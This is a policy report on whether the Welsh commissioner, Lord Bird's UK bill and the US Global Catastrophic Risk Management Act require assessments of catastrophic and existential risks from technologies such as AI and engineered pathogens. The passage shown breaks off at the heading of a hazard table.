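# A duty on future-generations commissioners to assess catastrophic and existential risks from new technologies

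## What is a future-generations commissioner, and what counts as a catastrophic or existential risk?

A future-generations commissioner is a public official who represents the interests of people who will live in the future, most of whom have not been born yet. Wales has had one since 2016. Hungary, Israel and Malta have also created similar offices under various names. Supporters usually start from a weakness of electoral politics: governments face voters every few years, but the costs of a neglected problem, such as climate change or public debt, can fall decades later on people who have no vote today.

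Most of these offices have worked on the environment, health, transport and other routine government matters. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, argued that any such institution should also have an explicit mandate to consider existential risks from new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology. Whether the law should require a commissioner to assess those risks depends partly on what the office can do and partly on what counts as a catastrophic or existential risk.

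### Who appoints the commissioner, and what the office can do

Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched the world's liberal democracies for public bodies that represent the interests of future people in government or parliament. He found 25, of which 16 still existed. Most were committees of politicians and officials, or councils on which business, unions and environmental groups hold seats. The other nine were what Rose calls independent guardians. Their members are chosen for their expertise and usually cannot hold a political post at the same time, and ministers and parliament usually cannot direct their work. Commissioners belong to this group. Only four of the nine still existed, although two of the five that closed had direct successors.

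Appointment rules vary widely between countries. Under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, Welsh ministers choose the commissioner after consulting a committee of the Welsh parliament. Hungary's parliament elected its first ombudsman for future generations, who had to be a lawyer with expertise in environmental or conservation law and could not have held office or belonged to a party in the previous four years. In Israel, a public committee examined the candidates and nominated at least two, and the speaker of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, then appointed one with the agreement of a parliamentary committee. The Welsh method has a drawback, since ministers select the person who will monitor them. Some of the practitioners and researchers interviewed for *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) suggested moving the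 appointment to parliament.

A commissioner may answer to a different body from the one that appoints them. Ministers appoint the Welsh commissioner, but Averchenkova and colleagues list the commissioner as an independent statutory officer accountable to parliament. Hungary's current deputy commissioner also answers to parliament and works within the national human rights institution. Malta's guardian is connected to a ministry. The European Union's Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness is a member of the EU's executive and so is not independent of it.

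Almost all the bodies in Rose's survey can give advice, speak to the public and make recommendations on their own initiative, and some also monitor what government does and review the results. Rose found that only four of the 25 have "hard power", which he defines as at least one instrument that the recipient cannot simply ignore. The weakest such instrument is a right to a written answer. Welsh public bodies, for example, must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations and explain any refusal. Stronger instruments are rare. Israel's commissioner could delay legislation, and Hungary's ombudsman could go to court. Both offices lost those powers or closed within about five years of opening, and Averchenkova and colleagues report that politicians had come to see them as too intrusive.

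### Catastrophic and existential risk

Researchers use "global catastrophic risk" for the possibility of an event that does very great harm across several continents. The Global Challenges Foundation acknowledges in *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* that there is no universally accepted definition, but a common threshold is the death of a tenth of the world's population. Jones and colleagues use the threshold from a 2016 report by the same foundation, which is the death of roughly 10% of people or comparable damage. With a little over eight billion people alive, 10% is more than 800 million deaths.

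Very few events in recorded history have come near killing 10% of humanity. According to a HuffPost article on global catastrophes, the 1918 influenza killed as many as one person in twenty and the Black Death nearer to one in six, though other estimates for the Black Death are closer to one in ten. The 10% threshold is a convention, and a strict reading would exclude a pandemic that killed 8% of humanity, or some 650 million people.

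Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk. *Existential Risk* (Global Priorities Project, 2017) defines it as the risk of humanity's premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A catastrophe that left some people alive but unable ever to rebuild a society would therefore also count.

Existential catastrophes are a subset of global catastrophes, as nuclear war illustrates. Some models suggest that smoke from a regional war with 100 weapons would cool the climate enough to put two billion people at risk of starvation, although the Global Priorities Project warns that this may be pessimistic. If half of those people died, the war would pass the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, but it would not be existential, because humanity would very probably survive and could in time recover. In one model of an all-out exchange of 4,000 weapons, temperatures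 fall by about 8°C and farming becomes impossible for four to five years, which could leave survivors in parts of Australia and New Zealand in a very precarious position. If they died out or never recovered, the catastrophe would also be existential. The climate effects are very uncertain in both cases. It is also hard to say at what point recovery becomes impossible, because no event in the last few thousand years has killed more than about 20% of humanity.

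Some existential catastrophes might involve few deaths. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Such a takeover might kill far fewer than one person in ten, but it would still count as a global catastrophic risk because the usual definition includes "comparable damage" as well as deaths. If the definition counted only deaths, some existential risks would not be global catastrophic risks.

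Greaves also shows that the meaning of "existential" is still disputed. One definition covers any event that in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future. But nobody could be certain at the time whether an event qualified, since a world dictatorship that looked permanent might collapse after thirty years. Greaves prefers to call an event existential if, on the available evidence, it greatly reduces the expected value of the future, though she does not claim to have proved the case for this definition. This second definition is more practical for anyone writing an assessment because it depends on present evidence and not on how history turns out. It still requires a view about what makes the future valuable, and philosophers disagree about that, including about how bad extinction itself would be.

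Other authors distinguish catastrophic from existential risks differently. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in a report for the research organisation RAND, reserve "existential" for human extinction and class a severe setback to civilisation as catastrophic. Jones and colleagues also count the end of civilisation as existential. Two official documents could therefore put the same collapse in different categories while both using defensible definitions.

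### Continuing and emerging risks

Jones and colleagues separate continuing risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics, which could occur in any given year, from emerging risks, which may be unlikely today but will become much more likely as conditions change. They count advanced AI, synthetic biology and catastrophic climate change as emerging risks. They think the continuing risks are generally well understood and the emerging ones are not.

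Historical records show how often natural hazards occur, and on that basis the Global Priorities Project judges it very unlikely that one will extinguish humanity in the next hundred years. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, but estimates of the chance that a nuclear war ends in an existential catastrophe still span very wide ranges. Continuing risks do have a known mechanism and some history of near misses, whereas even the mechanism of an emerging risk may be in dispute.

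Natural pandemics are a continuing risk and could kill enormous numbers of people, but there are reasons to doubt that they could cause human extinction. The Global Priorities Project reports that researchers ascribed only 31 of the 833 plant and animal extinctions recorded since 1500 to infectious disease, and none of the mammals or amphibians among them had a worldwide range. A very lethal pathogen also tends to kill its hosts before they can pass it on, which favours milder strains. Engineered pathogens are an emerging risk because biotechnology may allow people to make pathogens that are both very lethal and easily spread. In "gain-of-function" research, scientists alter a pathogen to give it new properties, and the Global Priorities Project takes some of this work as evidence that it is feasible to create a bird flu able to spread between humans.

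The boundary also moves over time. When Jones and colleagues first published their classification in 2018, few people outside the technology industry had used an advanced AI system. Such systems are now in everyday use. A law with a fixed list of "emerging" risks would therefore need regular revision.

### Assessing, considering, acting and reporting

Discussions of a commissioner's role often fail to distinguish between four tasks that require different people and powers. Suppose a government wants to fund ten laboratories of a new type, where scientists will modify dangerous viruses to develop vaccines against them.

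Assessing the risk means finding out how likely a disaster is and how much harm it would do, and recording the answer. The standard method multiplies the size of the possible damage by its probability, as Rhodes, Baum and colleagues explain in *Resetting the frame* (2016). The assessor would break the disaster into steps. With invented figures, the calculation might run as follows:

- Each laboratory has a 1 in 500 chance per year that an infected worker carries a modified virus outside. For ten laboratories that makes 1 in 50.
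- An escape has a 1 in 20 chance of starting a pandemic, which brings the annual probability to 1 in 1,000.
- Such a pandemic has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a tenth of humanity, so the annual probability of a global catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. Over twenty years it is about 1 in 5,000.

A 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 800 million people amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths a year. Few governments would accept a research programme that killed that many people every year. The figure is only as reliable as the weakest estimate used to calculate it. If the assessor's estimate of the chance that an escape starts a pandemic is ten times too high or too low, the final figure will be too. The calculation also leaves out theft and deliberate misuse, for which frequencies are much harder to find. A health agency, a panel of scientists or a commissioner with enough expert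 staff could do this work.

Whoever takes the decision, in this case the minister who approves the money, is responsible for considering the risk. A duty to consider requires the minister to weigh the assessment against the vaccines that the laboratories might produce, but the minister may still fund all ten laboratories after doing so.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, distinguishes three layers of defence against a catastrophe. Prevention stops it from starting. For instance, the government could refuse to fund the most dangerous experiments or insist on stricter containment. Response uses measures such as surveillance and quarantine to keep an outbreak from reaching global scale. Resilience helps humanity survive a global catastrophe that the other two layers have failed to stop, for instance with food reserves. Ministers, regulators,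 health services and laboratories control these measures, and a commissioner normally controls none of them. One person close to the Welsh office told Averchenkova and colleagues that the commissioner "doesn't have the power to stop things from happening".

Reporting makes the findings known to people who can question them. Without it, a government could commission an excellent assessment and neither publish it nor act on it. The assessor might send its findings to parliament and publish them, leaving out technical details that could help someone build a weapon. The minister might then have to explain publicly why they accept or reject any advice.

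Existing offices are better suited to assessing and reporting than to considering and acting, which are left to ministers. Rose found that all 25 bodies helped set the agenda, but fewer than half helped draft policy, and only Israel's commissioner had a part in adopting it. A Welsh case shows how this division can work in practice. The commissioner opposed a plan to spend £1.4 billion on a motorway near Newport, arguing that the money would do more good in public transport. The first minister cancelled the road in 2019 and said publicly that the 2015 Act had been instrumental in the decision, although Averchenkova and colleagues caution that it is difficult to separate the Act's effect from other influences.

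Confusing the tasks would cause practical problems. A commissioner with a vague duty to "address" existential risk would be blamed for outcomes that only ministers and laboratories can change. If a minister had a duty to consider the risk but nobody had a duty to assess it, the minister would have little to rely on except guesswork.

A legislature creating such a duty therefore has to decide which of the four tasks the duty requires and how large a harm must be before the duty applies. It has to choose who holds the duty, which could be the commissioner, a minister or a separate scientific body. It also has to decide whether the results go to the minister alone, to parliament or to the public, and whether any of them can demand a response.

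## Do existing and proposed commissioner laws cover catastrophic risk?

The Welsh commissioner has no legal duty to assess catastrophic or existential risks. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* leaves the office free to study them, but the commissioner's duties concern how well public bodies plan for the long term. Lord Bird, an independent member of the House of Lords, later proposed a bill for the whole United Kingdom that would have required a government minister to assess unlikely but very harmful risks, looking at least 25 years ahead. The bill would also have created a commission for future generations, but without giving it responsibility for that assessment. The bill never became law.

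### The Welsh commissioner's duties and powers

Under section 18 of the Act, the commissioner's general duty is to promote the "sustainable development principle", under which public bodies should meet today's needs without reducing future generations' ability to meet theirs. The commissioner must act as a guardian of that ability and encourage public bodies to take greater account of the long-term impact of what they do. The commissioner must also monitor and assess how far public bodies are meeting the "well-being objectives" that each sets for itself under the Act.

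A commissioner could reasonably argue that guarding against extinction is part of the job, because extinction would end future generations' ability to meet any needs, but that argument does not create a duty to assess the risk. Section 18 requires the commissioner to assess only progress towards objectives that public bodies have chosen. The Act now covers 56 public bodies, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025). If none of them has an objective about engineered pandemics, the commissioner has no progress on that subject to assess.

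The commissioner's powers are wider than the duty. Section 19 allows the commissioner to advise public bodies, "which includes providing advice on climate change", the only hazard named in the part of the Act that deals with the commissioner. It also allows research into the sustainable development principle and related matters that affect the economic, social, environmental or cultural well-being of Wales. A study of what an engineered pandemic would do to Wales would probably qualify, but it would have to compete for staff time with the office's other work, including the roughly 800 requests for advice and assistance it receives in an average year.

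The commissioner's strongest power is to review, under section 20, whether a public body is safeguarding the ability of future generations to meet their needs. If a Welsh health board agreed to host one of the ten virus laboratories in the earlier example, the commissioner could open a review, require the board to supply relevant information unless the law forbids it, and recommend that the board study the consequences of a virus escaping. The recommendation would have to concern the board's well-being objectives or the steps it takes to meet them, so the laboratory would need some connection with an objective.

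Section 22 would then oblige the board to take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendation, unless it had good reason not to or chose an alternative. The board would also have to publish a response to the commissioner, though the section sets no deadline. The commissioner could get a public answer to a question about catastrophic risk, but the Act would not require anyone to estimate the probability of an escape.

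If a private company built the laboratory for itself, the commissioner could not review it. The Act allows the commissioner to advise other people whose work may contribute to the national well-being goals, but those people do not have to respond. This limit matters for AI because private companies develop most of the leading systems, and few of those companies are based in Wales.

The duty to respond in section 22 also has a gap, because it covers only recommendations that follow a review. Under section 21, the commissioner may recommend changes to the national well-being goals or to the indicators that measure progress towards them. A commissioner might propose an indicator for how well Wales could cope with a severe engineered pandemic, and would have to publish the proposal, but Welsh ministers could leave it unanswered without breaching section 22.

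The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review* of the Welsh Government, the second under the commissioner's review power, examined how the government was implementing the Act. It led to a checklist that public bodies can use to judge whether they think long-term, prevent problems and involve the public. The checklist may improve planning in general, but an organisation could score well on it without considering catastrophic risks such as engineered pathogens.

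### Two reports about the future

The Act requires the commissioner and Welsh ministers to publish separate reports. Under section 23, the commissioner must report on the improvements public bodies should make, including how they could better safeguard future generations' ability to meet their needs and take greater account of long-term impacts. The report does not have to cover which dangers future generations face or how likely those dangers are.

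The Act ties the timing of this report to elections, although people often call it five-yearly. The reporting period begins the day after ministers publish their own report on future trends and ends a year before the next general election to the Welsh parliament, the Senedd. The commissioner published the latest report in 2025, ahead of the 2026 election. The current Senedd is due to sit until 2030, so the next report should appear by about spring 2029. Ministers can change the reporting period by regulations, and the commissioner can publish other papers in the meantime, but four years is a long time to wait for the main statutory report if a technology is changing quickly.

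The commissioner must consult groups that are better placed to discuss public services than extreme risks. They include every public body covered by the Act and representatives of residents, businesses, trade unions and voluntary organisations. The list contains no scientific academy, security agency or emergency-planning body. A statutory advisory panel includes the commissioners for children, older people and the Welsh language, and the Chief Medical Officer for Wales, who would know about pandemics. Ministers may appoint additional members after consulting the commissioner, so an expert in AI or biological security could join without a change in the law.

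The ministers' report is more directly about the future. Section 11 of the Act, headed *Future trends report*, requires them to predict "likely future trends" in the economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being of Wales, and to publish the report within 12 months after each general election. They must take account of United Nations action on the Sustainable Development Goals and of the latest official assessment of the risks to the United Kingdom from climate change.

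The word "likely" excludes most catastrophic risks. In the laboratory example, the invented annual chance of a global catastrophe was 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 4,000 over 25 years. A minister could accept those figures and still leave the risk out of the report, because such an event is not likely. A sudden catastrophe is also hard to describe as a trend. Ministers could still include such risks, because they may add any related information they consider appropriate.

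Section 11 requires ministers to take an existing risk assessment on climate change into account, whatever they think of the subject, and that assessment can cover unlikely harms. The section contains no equivalent requirement for pandemics, nuclear war or AI.

The Welsh Government's first future trends report, published in May 2017, followed the wording of the Act closely. *Predicting the future of Wales* (Senedd Research, 2017) cites population growth, economic growth and flooding as examples of the report's subjects. The next edition is due by May 2027. The commissioner must take the latest trends report into account when writing the section 23 report, including any analysis of extreme risks. If ministers leave out such an analysis, the commissioner can still raise the subject but will have to find the evidence elsewhere.

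### What the commissioner has published about AI and extreme risk

Derek Walker, the current commissioner, organised his 2025 report around five "missions": implementing the Act, climate and nature, health, culture and the Welsh language, and the economy. He discusses AI in the health chapter, in a short passage on health and social care. He expects AI and digital technology to improve services, speed up research and strengthen preparation for disease outbreaks, but warns that badly designed systems could reinforce inequality. These issues matter to a health service but are far removed from a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

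The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales also made eleven calls to action in the report, on subjects including wages, culture, prevention budgets and private finance for nature recovery. None of them mentions AI or catastrophic risk. In one, however, Walker asks the Welsh Government for a long-term plan to improve food security, which could help people survive a collapse in world trade or harvests, whatever caused it. A commissioner can improve resilience in this way without assessing any particular disaster, though a plan for ordinary shortages might be far too small for a global shortage.

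Walker uses much stronger language about the environment. He writes that the decline of nature, together with climate change and pollution, "threatens human well-being and life on Earth", and warns of a potentially irreversible loss of the natural systems that sustain life. This is close to the language of existential risk, although he does not estimate the chance of extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation.

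He also recommends that each public services board, a partnership of local public bodies, assess the climate risks to its communities by the end of 2027 and update the findings every five years. Public bodies would have to use the results in their planning. The office is therefore already willing to call for assessments of a particular hazard, but this recommendation was Walker's choice. Without a statutory duty, a later commissioner could recommend the same for engineered pandemics or AI, or drop the subject entirely.

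Wales's experience with climate change also suggests that public bodies may not plan for a hazard even when the law names it. In the same report, Walker found that 84% of public bodies and public services boards had objectives or steps on cutting carbon emissions, but he found too few on climate risk and adaptation. He also found that well-being objectives did not consistently influence senior managers' decisions about money, services or risk assessment. Climate change has official targets, a specialist advisory committee and decades of evidence behind it, so a new duty on less familiar risks would probably face at least as much difficulty.

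After the 2026 election, Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, returned to long-term planning. His discussion paper *A Senedd for Future Generations* (2026) proposed a parliamentary Committee for the Future. Its members could examine bills for their long-term effects, scan for new developments and hold inquiries into "emerging risks and opportunities". The commissioner might advise it much as the Auditor General for Wales advises the committee that examines public spending.

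Such a committee could hold an inquiry into catastrophic risks from AI, but the proposal would not require one. The paper's case for the committee refers to "technological disruption" alongside climate change, population change and inequality. In the paper's survey of other countries, Walker notes that parliaments in Chile, Uruguay and Kenya are using foresight work to explore the effects of AI. Finland's committee, which dates from 1993, examines a report on the future that the government produces each electoral term. A Welsh committee could similarly question ministers about the future trends report, including about any risks they had left out.

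Walker's accompanying article, *A Senedd that works for Future Generations*, lists AI among the changes he expects by 2050. He foresees more automation in every sector, more remote working and a move to digital public services, which could benefit rural areas but leave some people unable to use the services they need. He does not discuss extreme risks from AI. Like the health passage in his 2025 report, the article treats AI as an ordinary policy issue with benefits and manageable harms.

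This may be a sensible use of a small office. The UK government, not the Welsh Government, is responsible for national security, and the commissioner's statutory work is with Welsh public services. Walker also consulted the public when he set his priorities in 2023, and health and social care were among the top three concerns. People usually raise problems they have already experienced, such as long hospital waits, and no one has experienced an AI catastrophe. A commissioner who sets priorities by consultation is therefore unlikely to put such risks near the top unless the law or the evidence gives a reason to.

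The Welsh Act may soon change. The Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee called for a formal review of it in a March 2026 report, as Walker had done the year before. A review would give the Senedd an opportunity to decide whether the commissioner or ministers should assess catastrophic risks. Walker has the broader aims of strengthening the Act's effect and preparing for the United Nations' new development goals in 2030.

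### Clause 16 of Lord Bird's bill

The UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]*, in the version that Lord Bird introduced in May 2021, borrowed much of its structure from Wales. Public bodies would set well-being objectives, and a new Future Generations Commission would monitor them. The bill departed from the Welsh model in clause 16, which required a "futures and forecasting report" from the Secretary of State, the legal term for a senior government minister. The minister would have to publish it within 12 months of each general election, and it would contain:

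- possible long-term trends in the well-being of the United Kingdom, and plans to manage them
- an assessment, looking at least 25 years ahead, of environmental and global risks, new or growing risks, and "high-impact, low-probability risks"
- each government department's plans to prevent, manage and prepare for the consequences of those risks
- details of how the government assessed the trends and risks.

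Unlike a Welsh minister, a minister who followed this clause could not leave out every unlikely disaster. The catastrophe in the laboratory example would qualify as a low-probability risk with a very high impact. The clause also combines several tasks that the Welsh Act keeps separate, requiring the minister to assess the risks, collect plans for dealing with them, and publish the results along with the method. Outside experts would then have some chance of noticing if the government's method could not detect a new kind of risk.

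However, clause 16 does not mention existential risk, global catastrophic risk or AI, and neither do the other clauses from 1 to 39, which contain the bill's main duties to assess and report. The term "existential risk" does appear in Lord Bird's explanatory notes to the bill. Bird (2021), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* says the futures report is meant "to improve the United Kingdom's preparedness for existential risk". He adds that the National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious emergencies, looked only two years ahead at the time.

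The notes state that they are not part of the bill and that Parliament has not endorsed them. They show what Lord Bird wanted the clause to achieve, but a minister's duty would come from the wording of the clause, which sets no minimum level of harm. In everyday language, both human extinction and a flood that killed a thousand people would be high-impact, low-probability risks. A minister could fill a long report with floods, solar storms and financial crises, add a page on a pandemic like that of 1918, and claim to have covered every category.

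The broad wording could include technologies that nobody had thought of when the bill was written. There is also a good argument that the minister could not reasonably ignore existential risks from AI, since they are global, may grow and have a very high impact. But each category contains far more risks than one report could examine, and the clause has no rule for choosing between them. The minister would therefore retain a great deal of discretion over the most speculative risks, which are also the easiest to leave out.

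Clause 16 would require the minister to take account of three expert bodies, all of which cover environmental subjects: the UK's climate change committee and the international scientific panels on climate and on biodiversity. It also lists the United Nations' development goals and the views of people aged 11 to 25, but no expert source on AI, engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons. The minister could still seek one out, but would start with detailed evidence only on the environment. The minister could also omit anything whose publication would harm national security, which might apply to much of the evidence on engineered pathogens or on AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks.

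The timing could leave a report badly out of date. If clause 16 had been in force from December 2019, the first report would have been due by December 2020 and the second by July 2025, a year after the next election. The first deadline would have fallen almost two years before ChatGPT brought generative AI to a mass public. The minister could have published an update but would not have had to. Bird's notes describe a stricter rule that does not appear in clause 16, under which a report would also be due within 12 months of a new prime minister's appointment. That rule would have required a new report after the changes of prime minister in September and October 2022.

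### Who else would assess risks under the UK bill

The bill's most explicit language about collapse concerns the economy. Clause 20 would have required the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body whose staff already produce the UK's official economic forecasts, to estimate the likelihood of a severe downturn and of "total economic collapse". Bird wrote in his notes that the office should use forecasts of 25 years or more and weigh the uncertainty about events such as a future pandemic against the damage they could do to public finances. To do this properly, the office would have had to consider some global catastrophes, though only for their effects on the economy.

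The bill would also have given every public body lighter duties. Clause 7 would have required each body to take account of the need "to forecast and manage emerging risks" that might undermine its objectives. Clause 11 would have required it to publish an assessment of the likely effects, over at least 25 years, of any change it proposed in policy, taxation or spending, or to explain why it did not need one. If the government planned to fund the ten virus laboratories, the responsible department would have had to do one or the other before going ahead. But the assessment would have covered the proposal's "likely impact". The word "likely" also causes trouble in Wales, and the department might conclude that a pandemic was not a likely result. The bill also exempted changes made for defence or national security from the requirement to publish.

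The bill gave the Future Generations Commission no comparable duty to assess risks. The commission's general duty was almost the same as the Welsh commissioner's, with an added responsibility to engage the public on issues affecting the country's long-term future. Its members would have been experts from the UK's nations and young people from the devolved countries. They could carry out research and reviews, and their main report would assess the improvements that public bodies should make. They would have to take the minister's futures report into account, but the bill did not require them to check its probabilities or look for important risks it had omitted.

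The Commission had stronger enforcement powers than its Welsh counterpart. It could investigate a public body and ask a court to order compliance with its recommendations, and the court could impose a fine. Members of the public could also go to court. But these powers applied to the duties to set and meet well-being objectives and to follow the Commission's recommendations, not to clause 16. A minister who published a careless assessment of existential risk would have faced criticism in Parliament and perhaps an ordinary legal challenge, but the Commission could not have used these powers to demand a better one.

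The futures report would still have had some influence on public bodies, because each would have had to explain how its objectives took the report into account and review them whenever a new edition appeared. If the report described the risk of engineered pandemics, for example, a health department would have had to explain what, if anything, it intended to do about them. But this influence would have depended on the quality of the minister's assessment, since public bodies would not have had to respond to a risk it left out.

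### What happened to the bill

Lord Bird tried several times to pass a law of this kind as a private member's bill. Such bills are introduced by individual members rather than the government, and they often run out of parliamentary time. An early version from January 2020 proposed a single commissioner and would have required companies to consider their impact on well-being (UK Parliament, 2020). By 2021 the bill proposed a commission instead, and its title no longer included the requirement on companies.

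The 2021 version made the most progress. It had its third reading, the final stage in the House of Lords, on 4 February 2022, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022). It reached the House of Commons four days later, where the Conservative MP Simon Fell sponsored it, but it did not become law before the parliamentary session ended.

Lord Bird reintroduced the bill on 8 July 2022, with the same wording for the futures and forecasting report. That session ended on 26 October 2023, and any bill that had not completed its passage by then could go no further, according to UK Parliament's *Private members' bills in the Lords in the 2022-23 session* (2023). Parliament's entry for the bill lists it as neither withdrawn nor defeated, so it ran out of time. There does not appear to be a later version. Parliament's failure to pass the bill is therefore weak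 evidence about clause 16 in particular. The bill also contained a new commission, duties on every public body and a right to sue, and members could have objected to any of those while supporting a 25-year risk assessment.

### Proposals in Scotland, Australia and New Zealand

Politicians in other countries have proposed similar offices. Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill in March 2025. It proposed a future generations commissioner and a duty on public bodies to have due regard to the need to promote well-being and sustainable development. In Australia, the independent MP Sophie Scamps introduced a bill in February 2025 to create a national commissioner, but it lapsed the following month when parliament dissolved for an election. New Zealand's Opportunity Party proposed a future generations act in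 2026 but did not include it in its published conditions for supporting a government. Researchers in New Zealand have also suggested a commissioner for extreme risks.

The Welsh Act is an obvious model for such a law, but copying its general duty would reproduce its main gap. The new commissioner would monitor how public bodies plan for the future but would not have to identify events that might prevent that future. Copying clause 16 of the UK bill would fill part of the gap, but the drafter would still need to decide whether to name catastrophic risks and who should check the minister's work.

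### Who must assess what

The table compares the main duties to assess in the Welsh Act and the 2021 version of the UK bill.

| Law or bill | Who assesses | What they must assess | Timing and period covered | Is catastrophic risk or AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh Act, section 18 | Commissioner | How far public bodies are meeting their well-being objectives | Continuing duty; no set period | No |
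| Welsh Act, section 23 | Commissioner | Improvements that public bodies should make | Once per Senedd term, at least a year before the election; no set period | No |
| Welsh Act, section 11 | Welsh ministers | Likely future trends in well-being, taking account of the UK climate risk assessment | Within 12 months of an election; no set period | No; climate change is the only hazard named |
| UK bill, clause 11 | Public bodies | Likely impact of proposed changes in policy, tax or spending | With each proposal; at least 25 years | No |
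| UK bill, clause 16 | Secretary of State | Long-term trends and risks, including high-impact, low-probability risks | Within 12 months of an election; at least 25 years for risks | No; "existential risk" appears only in the explanatory notes |
| UK bill, clause 20 | Office for Budget Responsibility | Economic risks, including the likelihood of "total economic collapse" | When needed; no set period | Economic collapse only |
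| UK bill, clause 34 | Future Generations Commission | Improvements that public bodies should make | Before each new futures report; no set period | No |

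## What happened when the United States required an assessment of existential risk?

In December 2022 the United States Congress passed a law requiring the federal government to assess global catastrophic and existential risks, including those from new technologies. The first assessment came out in October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline for reporting to Congress. It covered AI but concluded that nobody could yet reliably estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. The law led to an assessment, but there is much less evidence that it has improved the country's preparations.

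The United States has no future-generations commissioner, and the law gives the duty to a cabinet secretary. The case is still useful because the law explicitly requires the government to assess existential risk, which neither the Welsh Act nor Lord Bird's bill did.

### What the Act requires

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act began in June 2022 as a separate Senate bill to create an interagency committee, according to Congress Docket's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*. Congress passed a revised version that December as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023. The final text gives the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the administrator of the department's Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

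These two must coordinate the assessment with representatives of 16 groups of officials listed in federal law. The groups include the President's national security adviser, the director of the FBI, the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation, and the secretaries responsible for defence, energy, health and foreign affairs. The secretary must also regularly consult experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from "emerging technologies", a phrase broad enough to include AI.

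The secretary must then report to four congressional committees. The first report was due by 23 December 2023, and another is due every ten years. Each report must include:

- expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately
- analyses of the most worrying individual threats, with separate estimates "where reasonably feasible and credible"
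- a comprehensive list of potential threats, even very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and why
- an explanation of what limits the assessment and how research, money or new powers could help
- proposals for assessing the risks continuously.

A secretary could not meet these requirements with a long report on floods and financial crises, which might have been enough from a British minister under clause 16.

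The Act also requires a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe. The secretary must add it as an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which sets out how federal agencies work together in an emergency. FEMA lists four of these plans, covering prevention, protection, mitigation, and response and recovery. The planners must assume that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are fighting a war or otherwise cannot help much.

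FEMA's administrator must lead a national exercise to test the strategy within a year of the annex's completion. The secretary must report to Congress on the results within a year of the exercise. The U.S. Code sets no deadline for the annex itself, so if the secretary never adds it, the deadlines for the exercise and the report never start.

The strategy is mostly about response and resilience. If the United States funded the ten virus laboratories in the earlier example, the annex would deal with food, medical care and communications during a pandemic, but would not have to address whether the laboratories should open. The Act also gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. The secretary could ask an AI company for its safety test results but could not use the Act to compel the company to share them.

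### How RAND carried out the assessment

The department and FEMA asked the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a research centre that RAND operates for the department, to do the assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics (including synthetic biology) and supervolcanoes.

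The Act gives these six hazards as examples and asks for a comprehensive list. Willis and colleagues assessed only those six, although they warned that others could emerge at any time. Their report mentions severe solar storms only to illustrate how a government might manage a risk. Anyone drafting a similar law can expect assessors to study only the risks it gives as examples.

The researchers searched academic databases by keyword and summarised the unclassified literature they found. Several of the officials named in the Act have access to secret information about nuclear weapons or terrorism, but the public assessment does not use it. The report includes a disclaimer that its results do not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion.

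For each hazard, the team described how a catastrophe could happen and considered four types of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They sorted deaths only into broad bands, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more". They included the other three types because a count of deaths alone would miss some catastrophes.

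They also rated how well researchers understand each stage of a disaster. They had high confidence that people can recover from events below the catastrophic level and that extinction is permanent. They had medium confidence in researchers' understanding of how societies recover from catastrophes, since there are some historical examples. They had low confidence about what would turn a catastrophe into the collapse of civilisation, or a collapse into extinction. Low confidence here means that the current understanding could easily change, not that these outcomes are improbable.

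Willis and colleagues chose not to make probabilities their main result. They thought there was too little evidence about several of the hazards, and that surveying experts would not make up for this when a risk was very new or poorly understood. They also argued that ranking hazards as different as volcanoes and AI by a single number would hide more than it revealed. Describing each step towards disaster can at least show a government where it could intervene.

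This approach is reasonable for individual hazards, and the Act allows for it by asking for estimates only where they are feasible and credible. But the Act does not attach that condition to the estimate of total risk over 30 years. Willis and colleagues do not include this estimate in their list of the tasks they undertook to meet the Act. They conclude that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably continue to rise in the next decade, but do not estimate how large it is. A committee member could not use that conclusion to judge whether the country spends too little on these risks, or to check in ten years whether the situation has improved.

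### What the assessment found about each hazard

Willis and colleagues judged the evidence good enough to call supervolcanic eruptions and major asteroid or comet impacts very unlikely. They put the annual chance of a supereruption, the largest class of volcanic eruption, at 0.0067%, or about 1 in 15,000. That is roughly 1 in 500 over the Act's 30-year period. An object about 3 km wide, large enough to devastate the planet, hits the Earth about once in 10 million years, which gives a chance of about 3 in a million over 30 years.

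The table summarises the assessment by Willis and colleagues of all six hazards.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
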